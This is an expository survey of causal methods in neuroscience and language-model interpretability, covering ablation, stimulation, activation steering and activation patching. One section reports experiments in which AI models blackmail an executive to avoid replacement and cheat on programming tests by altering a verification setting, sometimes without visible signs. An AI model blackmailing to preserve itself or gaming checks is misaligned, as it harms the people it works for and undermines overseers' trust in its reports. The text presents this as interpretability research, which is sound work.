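If the behaviour really survives, the experimenter can look for compensation by measuring what other parts do before and after the removal. In a network, the experimenter can also test for compensation directly by repeating the removal while holding later components at their normal values. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backup heads this way, the score fell by a further 0.57, so the change in those heads had been supporting the behaviour.

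Another good test is to remove a suspected backup along with the original part. Bell and Bultitude describe how the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each produce eye movements. Animals recover from the permanent loss of either one, but losing both causes a lasting deficit. In GPT-2, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

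To find an unknown backup, Gong and colleagues rank every head by how much more its removal matters once the original heads are gone. This ranking picked out GPT-2's eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they first removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, and the AUROC fell to 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a similar control in a vision model and also found that compensation depended on what the removed part computed, not on the size of the disturbance. The ranking was less reliable across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, where its average rank correlation with each head's actual share of the repair was only 0.12.

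One can also delete a whole circuit and search for a new one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In all four models tested, the second search found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour. This makes a small, self-contained backup unlikely, but the search could still miss a backup spread thinly over many connections.

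Finally, the experimenter should change the state without deleting it, by reversing it or replacing it with its value from another input. If the output changes to match, the state influences the output even though the behaviour survives without it. If neither removing nor changing the state has any effect, and compensation doesn't explain why, the experimenter has good grounds to say that the state doesn't drive the behaviour under the conditions tested.

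## Activating a representation: stimulation and steering

Activating a state allows a more demanding prediction than removing it, because behaviour should change in the specific way the state's supposed content implies. If a group of neurons represents rightward motion, exciting them should make an animal report rightward motion more often, not just perform worse at the task. An experimenter who removes a state looks for a failure, which can have many causes. Neuroscientists activate neurons with electric current or light, while interpretability researchers add numbers to a network's activations, which they call steering.

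### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

In the motion area MT, more than 90% of neurons have a preferred direction, meaning that each fires most when something moves that way. Neighbouring neurons usually share a preference, so a weak current can excite many neurons that prefer one direction and few that prefer others. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments that used this arrangement.

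Three monkeys watched a cloud of dots in which some moved together while the rest jumped about at random. They reported the direction of the shared motion by looking at one of two lights. The dots moved either in the direction preferred by the neurons at an electrode in the brain or in the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a 10-microamp current through the electrode while the dots were visible. A current of that size directly excites neurons within about 0.085 millimetres of the tip.

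The researchers expressed the current's effect as the change in the dots that would have shifted the monkey's choices by the same amount. At one site, the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and at another, 20.1%. So if 5% of the dots were moving the opposite way, stimulating the first site would make the monkey choose as though 2.7% were moving the preferred way.

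The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed choices toward the preferred direction. If the current were equally likely to push choices toward or away from the preferred direction at each site, a result of at least 29 out of 30 would occur by chance about once in 35 million times.

Newsome and colleagues think it unlikely that the current pushed the monkey's eyes toward one of the lights without affecting how it saw the motion, partly because the lights' positions varied widely and had no fixed relation to any direction of motion. When they moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons don't cover, the effect shrank greatly or vanished, although the monkey still answered with its eyes. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* provides similar evidence from a neighbouring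 area, MSTd. At one site, where neurons preferred clockwise rotation and rightward motion, stimulation biased judgements of rotation toward "clockwise" and judgements of straight motion toward "rightward".

The MT result also suggests that the area is instructive and not merely permissive, a question that Newsome and colleagues' lesions of MT had left open. In one experiment, the current favoured one direction at one electrode position and the opposite direction a quarter of a millimetre away, which a steady, unspecific drive would not do.

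Stimulating a brain region sometimes produces the perception that the region's responses would predict, but not always. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, review a case in which a patient saw a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated a region that responded most to blue-purple. Results for face-selective regions were less consistent. In one study, stimulation often produced face-related hallucinations or disrupted the naming of familiar faces, but in another it produced only a simple spot of light or nothing. Cicmil and Krug suggest that some areas may need more complex patterns of activity than a current at one point can create. Finding no effect from stimulation is therefore weak evidence that the neurons don't matter.

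### Making mice lick in the wrong place

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) chose individual neurons to activate based on what they responded to, whereas an electrode excites whichever neurons are near it. They worked on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

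Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, they had to wait three seconds in a reward zone near the end and lick at least three times. A trial failed if they licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the back wall. The researchers recorded about 605 neurons per session, including about 141 place cells. They then used light to activate one group of neurons for a second as the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track. On average, 13.7 of the targeted place cells responded in each session, compared with about one from the group they were not targeting.

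| Neurons activated | Sessions | Licking at the stimulation point | Effect further along the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | 12 | increased | less licking in the reward zone |
| Place cells for the start zone | 9 | no increase | more time beyond the reward zone |
| Neurons that are not place cells | 10 | no increase | no change in time beyond the reward zone |
| None | 12 | no increase | no change in time beyond the reward zone |

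The number of active neurons cannot explain the result, because more neurons responded in the sessions without place cells than in the others. Licking also increased more when more reward-zone cells responded, though this relationship was barely significant.

Extra licking could mean that the mice thought they were in the reward zone, but they would also lick more if the cells represented an expected reward or simply triggered licking. In a second test, activating start-zone cells in the middle of the track made mice more likely to run past the reward zone than activating reward-zone cells did, as expected if the mice had underestimated how far they had come.

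The stimulation was weaker on average than the cells' natural activity, so the effect doesn't require an unusually strong signal. But the cells fired in the wrong place, at the same time as the usual cells for the middle of the track. Robinson and colleagues found that activating place cells also suppressed others, and that place cells' preferred locations later shifted toward the middle of the track. In later trials with reward-zone stimulation, mice began slowing before they reached the light, which suggests they had learned to anticipate it. The immediate effect of these few cells is therefore mixed with changes elsewhere in the network.

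### Adding a direction to a network's activations

The basic operation in a language model is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at some layer and token, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Researchers usually build v from contrasting examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested a standard method on four open models. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that shows a behaviour (such as flattering the user) and one that doesn't, and averages the differences between their activations:

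v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Suppose two pairs give differences of (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2). Their average is v = (2, 0), and both differences point almost exactly along it. Differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine of only 0.55 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that how closely the differences align with their average helps predict how reliably a vector steers.

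With v = (2, 0) and α = 1.5, the activation (1, 2) becomes (4, 2). Whether this is a large push depends on the usual size of the activations, so Raj also reports

η = |α| × (length of v) / (average length of an activation at that layer)

If activations have an average length of 10, then η = 1.5 × 2 / 10 = 0.3. Even η is hard to compare between studies that steer at different numbers of layers. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) used strengths of only 0.005 to 0.05, but added the vector at every layer, so the effects could add up.

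Researchers then vary α and plot the behaviour against it to get a dose–response curve. The curve is convincing if positive and negative α shift the behaviour in opposite directions and the effect grows with the dose over some range. Beyond that range, steering usually damages the model. Raj used nine strengths from −2 to 2 and also measured general ability on three benchmarks. For each behaviour, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy within a set limit, then tested it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks don't cover.

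### What a random direction can rule out

The standard control, which Xun used, is a random vector of the same length. It shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general, but it is a weak test of whether the original direction has the meaning its label suggests. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.016, so adding a random vector barely moves the activation along any particular direction the model uses.

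Pushes of equal length can also disturb the output by very different amounts, as in the earlier network whose output is p + q. Raj therefore added two controls. One was a vector built from the same examples with their labels shuffled. Following *SteerCheck* (2026), the other was a direction that changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. The real vectors outperformed these controls and the random directions by a wide margin.

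The vector for a competing concept is a stricter control than a random direction, because any general effect of asking for a concept should appear with both concept vectors. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) used this control and found that the vectors did not distinguish the two frameworks, which random directions alone could not have shown.

A random direction also cannot show whether steering changed a decision or only the label the model used to report it. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) used doses large enough to flip 78–99% of decisions, against 10–30% for a random direction of the same size. At such doses, steering can push the model toward one answer label, whatever that label means. If "A" means cooperate in half the prompts and defect in the other half, steering toward "A" raises cooperation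 in the first half and lowers it equally in the second. The average effect is then zero, even though many answers changed. Researchers need to look at the two halves separately to distinguish this from a vector that does nothing.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) on Anthropic's interpretability team used steering to test whether representations of emotion affect what a model prefers. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "calm", they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that explained half the variation in its activations on emotionally neutral text.

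To measure the model's preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders (64 × 63 = 4,032 questions), and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Activities that naturally activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74).

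The researchers then split the activities into two groups of 32 and steered only on the words describing activities in one group. They steered at several middle layers, with a strength of half the average length of an activation. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against an alternative would then be chosen 77% of the time after the increase, or 15% after the decrease.

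They repeated this with 35 vectors in all. For each one, they measured how well its natural activation predicted the model's preferences and how much steering with it changed the ratings. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85 across the vectors.

The experiment compared steered activities with unsteered ones, rather than with activities steered by random vectors of the same size. But the 35 vectors partly serve as controls for one another. If the ratings had changed only because strong steering disrupts the model, "blissful" and "hostile" should have shifted them in the same direction. Any bias toward answering "A" or "B" would largely cancel out, since the researchers asked every question in both orders.

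It is less clear that each vector had its own effect. The emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. This axis accounts for 26% of the variation among them and closely matches people's ratings of pleasantness. If every vector affected preferences only through its component along this axis, the correlation across vectors could still be 0.85. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a pleasant–unpleasant axis influences preferences than that each of the 35 emotions has a distinct influence. Some evidence of finer distinctions comes from models that process both images and text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that emotion vectors selectively changed how strongly the model predicted the matching emotion. Equally large pushes in random directions, or at right angles to the emotion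 vectors, did not reproduce this pattern. However, that test measured predictions about emotion rather than preferences.

None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues say. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) also questions whether the vectors work enough like human emotions to be called emotions.

### Blackmail and cheating

The same team tested whether emotion vectors affect harmful behaviour. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios (the released model rarely does). Steering toward "desperate" raised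 the rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it.

In a second test, the model faced programming tasks with requirements it could not honestly meet. Steering toward "desperate" again increased cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it. Some of the extra cheating under "desperate" came with methodical reasoning and no sign of emotion, so a person reading the text would not have noticed the change inside the model.

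Anthropic compares emotion vectors with one another in these tests and doesn't mention comparing them with random vectors of the same size. The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" still make it unlikely that steering changed behaviour simply by disrupting the model. Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, so it no longer had a secret to threaten to reveal. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate might conclude that strong anger had made the model safer.

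An independent experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, included random directions and a check on whether the model still wrote sensibly. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* used a similar scenario and a "desperate" minus "calm" vector built from 20 pairs of sentences.

| Push | Blackmail | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
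| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

A strong push toward "desperate" turned most answers into nonsense, so the low blackmail rate in the second column doesn't show that the push prevents blackmail. The best result is the fall from 67% to 13%, with every answer still coherent. The rise to 80% amounts to a difference of only two or three runs, since each condition had 15 to 20.

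The random directions are weak evidence for the author's claim that the emotion vector is special. The model mostly stayed coherent under a strong push toward "calm" but wrote only nonsense under a random push of the same size, so we can't tell whether the random push would have changed its decision. Random directions at strength 1, where the model stayed coherent, would have been more useful, but the experiment didn't include any.

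The same experiment found a direction that distinguished runs ending in blackmail from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.74 just before the model acted. Steering along this direction changed the blackmail rate by no more than chance could explain. Yet its cosine similarity with the emotion vector that did change behaviour was about 0.75. The author steered with the two at different layers and scales, and acknowledges that this could explain the difference in effect just as well as the emotional content could.

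### The emotion vectors in Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference study on Llama 3.1 8B with the same numbers of emotions, stories and activities. The vectors predicted preferences about as well as they had in Claude, but steering with them gave very different results.

| Measurement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation against preference, positive emotion | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
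| Natural activation against preference, "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Change in rating after steering, positive emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Change in rating after steering, "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between prediction and steering effect, 35 vectors | 0.85 | −0.962 |

Only three of the 35 vectors moved Llama's ratings in the expected direction. Hong still concludes that the vectors have a strong causal role, because the correlation is larger in magnitude than Claude's. The near-perfect correlation does suggest that the small effects were systematic rather than noise. But the test was meant to check whether steering changes behaviour in the predicted direction. Hong's passing threshold for the correlation ignored its sign, so a model that did the exact opposite of the prediction could pass.

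Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, arguing that positive emotions raise the model's preference for helpful activities but lower its preference for unsafe ones so much that the average falls. But Hong's accompanying post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, reports an earlier, smaller run on the same model, with 30 emotions and fewer stories. That run gave a correlation of 0.868, and all ten steering effects checked had the expected sign. The safety training was the same in both runs, so it cannot by itself explain why the sign changed.

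Llama's narrower range of ratings doesn't fully explain its small effects. Hong points out that the range is 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but dividing Claude's changes by 3.6 gives +59 and −84, still far from Llama's −4.6 and +0.7. On the usual Elo scale, a loss of 4.6 points lowers an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 49.3%.

Hong's choice of layer is a more likely cause. Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several middle layers, which they had found to matter most for preferences. Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model. By that layer, much of the relevant information about each activity may already have moved to the token where Llama answers, so changing the activity's own tokens would have little effect. Hong notes that using one layer could affect the size of the result. Hong also had to guess several details missing from the original paper,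 including how to calculate the ratings.

The replication also reports cosine similarities as high as 2.0 between Llama's activations and the emotion vectors, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. Those figures must be some other quantity, which undermines Hong's claim that Llama's activations align more strongly with the vectors than Claude's do.

Hong's study, which used another model, supports the finding that emotion vectors predict preferences, but it neither confirms nor refutes the finding that the vectors influence those preferences. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) also reproduced the arrangement of the 171 vectors and left steering for later work.

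### Adding emotion vectors and subtracting probe directions

A second follow-up, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, tested cheating in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models, so the results need more caution than usual. In the main task, the model has failed a programming test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat by changing a setting that marks the solution as verified. In a second task, it can cheat by copying the answer from a file.

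| Task | No steering | Toward "calm and confident" | Away from "calm and confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 26% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy from a file | 46% | 8% | 0% |

On the first task, steering one way along the vector seems to raise cheating and steering the other way seems to lower it, although with 50 runs per condition the rise to 44% is borderline. On the second, steering either way reduced cheating, so the vector does not control a general tendency to cheat. The vector combined calm with confidence, and calm alone had little effect on the first task, so the increase there does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's result for "calm".

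The author also trained probes on the model's activations to predict, among other things, whether an answer involved cheating. Subtracting the probes' directions while the model wrote new answers did not consistently reduce cheating. Two language models judged the answers. The average change in cheating was about zero according to one judge, while according to the other, cheating fell by 9 percentage points, mostly because of a single condition. The experiment could have missed an effect of about 20 points in any one condition.

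The results don't support the author's conclusion that adding a direction works where subtracting one does not. Pushing away from "calm and confident" is a subtraction, and it cut cheating from 26% to 4%. Subtracting another vector, built from stories about AI agents acting with or without permission, also reduced cheating in most of the conditions tested. The vectors that worked were average differences between contrasting stories, while the ones that failed were probe directions, which can point the wrong way for steering even when the probe is accurate. These probes were also not reliably accurate. In a related test, probes that predicted cheating before the model began to write fell close to chance on conditions left out of their training, so they had probably learned to recognise the conditions. Comparing adding with subtracting would require doing both with the same probe directions.

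### Can produce, or normally produces?

Suppose a network's output is y = x + 10 × max(0, d − 3), and d stays between 0 and 1 on every normal input. The second term is then zero on those inputs, so y equals x. If an experimenter raises d to 4, y rises by 10, even though d plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. Strong steering may similarly change a language model's behaviour by creating a state that the model would never reach by itself.

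Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested for this by comparing the size of successful steering vectors with the size of the changes that models make naturally. They gave two language models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They left the answers correct in some prompts and shuffled them among the examples in others, which hid the task. They then built a steering vector from the correct prompts and added it to the shuffled ones to make the model do the task.

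The vectors worked well, but they were much longer than the typical difference between the activations on a correct prompt and on its shuffled version. They were 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to match that difference, the vectors had almost no effect. The full-length vectors made the models answer correctly, but apparently not by recreating the models' normal state at that layer during the task. In Qwen, several other structured directions worked too at the same length, so the direction was not specific to the task either.

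The emotion experiments may have a similar problem. Hong describes Anthropic's charts for prompts that vary a number, such as a painkiller dose. The cosine between the activations and the emotion vectors stays within about ±0.08, so the natural signal along a vector is at most about 8% of the activation's length. Sofroniew and colleagues steered at 50% of that length, roughly six times as much, and at several layers. The comparison is rough, because the charts cover the token just before the model's reply and the steering was on the words for the activities, but it suggests that the changes of 212 and 303 points come from signals stronger than Claude normally produces.

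The next step is to test an intervention of the size that occurs naturally. If that succeeded, the experiment would be much closer to normal behaviour. A stronger test is whether later steps of the computation use the edited state correctly. Suppose a system tracks a number, and an experimenter changes its internal value from 3 to 5. The system should then reach 7 if the next instruction is "add 2", and 10 if it is "double it". An edit that only pushed the system toward one fixed answer could not produce both results.

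Shih and colleagues ran such a test on models they had trained to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They edited the internal value of one part of the written state and left the text unchanged. They based the size of the edit on the average difference between the two natural values. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits in unrelated directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is good evidence that the model computes from that state, though these models were specially trained to write down their intermediate steps.

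For tasks without such a clear rule, researchers have to combine several kinds of evidence, as Newsome and colleagues did for MT. After lesions there, monkeys needed three to eight times as much shared motion to judge direction, but they could still judge the orientation of a still pattern as well as before. Recordings showed that the normal signals were good enough for the task, since 76% of the neurons studied had a threshold within a factor of two of the monkey's own. Stimulating neurons in MT then shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the direction those neurons preferred.

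The emotion study provides part of this evidence. The emotion vectors' natural activity predicts Claude's preferences, and steering strongly with the vectors changes those preferences in the expected direction. To show that the vectors normally shape the preferences, researchers would also need to remove them while the model reads about the activities. If the vectors matter, removing them should shrink the gap in ratings between pleasant and unpleasant activities more than removing other directions that carry as much of the activations' variation.

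## Swapping states between inputs to trace their effect

Strong steering can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Activation patching reduces this risk by inserting a state that the same network computed on another input. Researchers can also choose which information to test by picking two inputs that differ only in that information.

### How activation patching works

Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and researchers want to know which parts of the model handle the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair this prompt with one that changes only the landmark, "The Louvre is in". One version of the experiment has five steps:

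1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run) and record the output.
3. Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its stored value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" toward "Rome".
5. Repeat this for every component of interest.

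The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put it on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The scores of different components need not add up to 1. For example, if one head passes the whole signal to a second, restoring either can give a score of 1.

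The result depends on what differs between the two prompts. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would pick out the parts of the model that handle language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would pick out the parts that select which fact to recall. Patching a component that does the same thing in both runs has no effect, even if the model couldn't answer without it. This was true of the gate in the earlier toy network, and it would also be true of a component that signals that a place name should come next.

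### Restoring and corrupting

The steps above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Resample ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the component by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run and checking for damage. Researchers often call the first method denoising and the second noising.

The two directions can give different results. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and component C combines them to produce the output.

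| How C combines A and B | Clean output | Corrupted output | Restore A only | Corrupt A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 if both are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR: 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum: A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND case, restoring A has no effect because B is still 0, but corrupting A changes the output to 0. In the OR case, restoring A restores the output, but corrupting A has no effect because B is still 1. Only restoring components one at a time would therefore miss both A and B in the AND circuit, and only corrupting them one at a time would miss both in the OR circuit.

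Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's starting activation breaks the behaviour. Of these, only the neuron brings the behaviour back when restored alone, because its stored value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". A high score from restoring a component may therefore show only that the information had reached that point, whether or not the component computed anything.

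Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, point out that most automated searches for circuits use corruption, so they tend to leave out redundant parts. Their method runs one search with corruption and another with restoration, then compares the results. If only corruption detects a connection, it belongs to an AND. If only restoration detects it, it belongs to an OR, and if both do, it belongs to a sum. In the language models they studied, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, while ANDs often joined different functions that the task required. The method requires the two searches to be equally strict. Otherwise, a connection in a sum could pass one threshold and narrowly fail the other, making it look like part of an AND or an OR.

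### Choosing the corrupted input

Researchers commonly corrupt an input either by replacing a word with a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, or by adding random numbers (Gaussian noise) to the activations that represent the word at the start of the network. Noise is convenient because it doesn't require a matching second prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found signs that it disrupts more than the information under test.

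Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a word with adding noise to it, using GPT-2 small and the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" after John has given something away. On normal prompts, the name-mover heads gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept this pattern but switched the names' roles. Adding noise to the second "John" left the heads with 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the normal activations of the heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but recommend replacing words whenever a suitable match exists.

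The result also depends on which word the experimenter changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of John, patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first mention of each name instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. Even a well-chosen pair of prompts can therefore miss important parts, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying several pairs.

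Mueller and colleagues go beyond ranking the methods and treat noise, constants and values from other inputs as different operations that reveal different kinds of component. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) gives an example from a chess-playing language model that does part of its reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. Replacing those vectors with noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector, did not measurably affect its play. Replacing them with zeros cut its rate of legal moves from 61% to 9%. The test with zeros alone would have suggested that the model relied on the vectors' content, but the other replacements also removed that content, without measurable harm.

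### Choosing the measure

The same change inside the network can alter the probability of the answer by very different amounts. If there are only two possible tokens and the logit difference between the correct token and the other is −1, adding 2 to the correct token's logit raises its probability from 27% to 73%. If the difference is already 3, the same addition raises the probability only from 95% to 99%.

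Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. They missed one of the two negative heads in GPT-2 small when they used probability, but found both when they used the logit difference.

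Both guides therefore favour the logit difference, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can give a good score to a patch that only damages the model. In the earlier example, the corrupted run has a logit difference of −2. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that both answers get the same logit, the difference rises to 0 and the score is 2/6 = 0.33, even though the patch has restored nothing. Looking at the two answers separately would reveal this, because the wrong answer would have become less likely without the right one gaining much. Accuracy misses any change too small to alter the model's top answer, so it is better suited to checking a finished circuit than to searching for its parts.

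### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching applies mediation analysis, a method for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease. The drug then has an indirect effect on the disease through aspirin, the mediator, and a direct effect by other routes.

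*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. This change in the output is the total effect of changing the word.

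To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Let Y(x, z) be the output when the prompt is x and the component has its value from run z. Measured as simple differences, the three effects are:

- total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
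- direct effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Restoring a component measures its indirect effect, and the normalised score is that effect divided by the total effect. In the earlier example, the total effect is 4 − (−2) = 6 and the indirect effect is 1 − (−2) = 3. If corrupting the same component in the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2, the direct effect is 2 − (−2) = 4.

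The direct and indirect effects add up to 7, more than the total effect of 6. They would add up to 6 if the component's contribution simply added to everything else. A larger sum suggests redundancy, and a smaller one suggests that parts are jointly required. In the OR circuit, A's direct and indirect effects are both 1, and the total is also 1. In the AND circuit, both are 0 and the total is 1. This also explains why the two directions of patching disagree. Restoring gives the indirect effect (3 in the example), while corrupting gives the total minus the direct effect (6 − 4 = 2).

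Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the network isn't linear. Patching all the attention heads at once also had nearly the same effect as the sum of the effects of patching each one separately, differing by at most 11.3%. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching them all. But they found this additivity for gender bias in these models, and it doesn't hold for every task. For example, GPT-2's name mover heads and their backups are highly redundant, so their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect.

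### Testing one route at a time

Patching a component changes everything that depends on it. If patching head A changes the output, A might act on the output directly, or only through a later head B. Path patching distinguishes these possibilities by changing A's contribution along one route while keeping it unchanged along the others.

Suppose a network takes an input x and computes f = 2x, then g = 3(x + f), and outputs y = x + f + g. On the clean input x = 1, f is 2, g is 9 and y is 12. On the corrupted input x = 0, all three are 0. Starting from the clean run, we can give f its corrupted value on one or both of its routes:

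| Where f takes its corrupted value | y | Fall from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| On both routes | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | 8 |
| Only on the route through g | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Only on the direct route to y | 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 | 2 |

Most of f's effect therefore passes through g. In a more complicated network, the effects of separate routes might not add up so neatly.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace the circuit behind GPT-2's choice of "Mary". They stored every head's output on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names. They then reran the original prompt with one head, the sender, set to its value from the other prompt, and froze all the other heads at their original values. This gave them the input that a chosen receiver would get if only the direct route from the sender changed. In a final run, they gave the receiver that input and let everything after it recompute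 normally.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the logits as the receiver, they found the name movers and the negative heads. They then investigated what determines where the name movers attend. An attention head compares a query, which specifies the information to look for, with a key at each earlier token. They patched the routes from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found four heads whose influence on those queries helped the model choose the correct name. Ordinary patching could have shown that these four heads matter, but not that they act through the name movers' queries.

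Path patching can also test whether an explanation is complete. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) list every route that is important according to an explanation, then send values from another input along all the other routes. If the explanation is complete, the output shouldn't change.

A well-known account of induction explains how a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text predicts "athan" after a new "N". In this account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head finds the token marked with "N", which is "athan", and copies it. In a test on a small two-layer model, the routes in this account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's errors. Adding some routes that carry information about the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. The account described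 a real part of the mechanism, but more than half of the effect was still unexplained at that stage.

### Where a model recalls a fact

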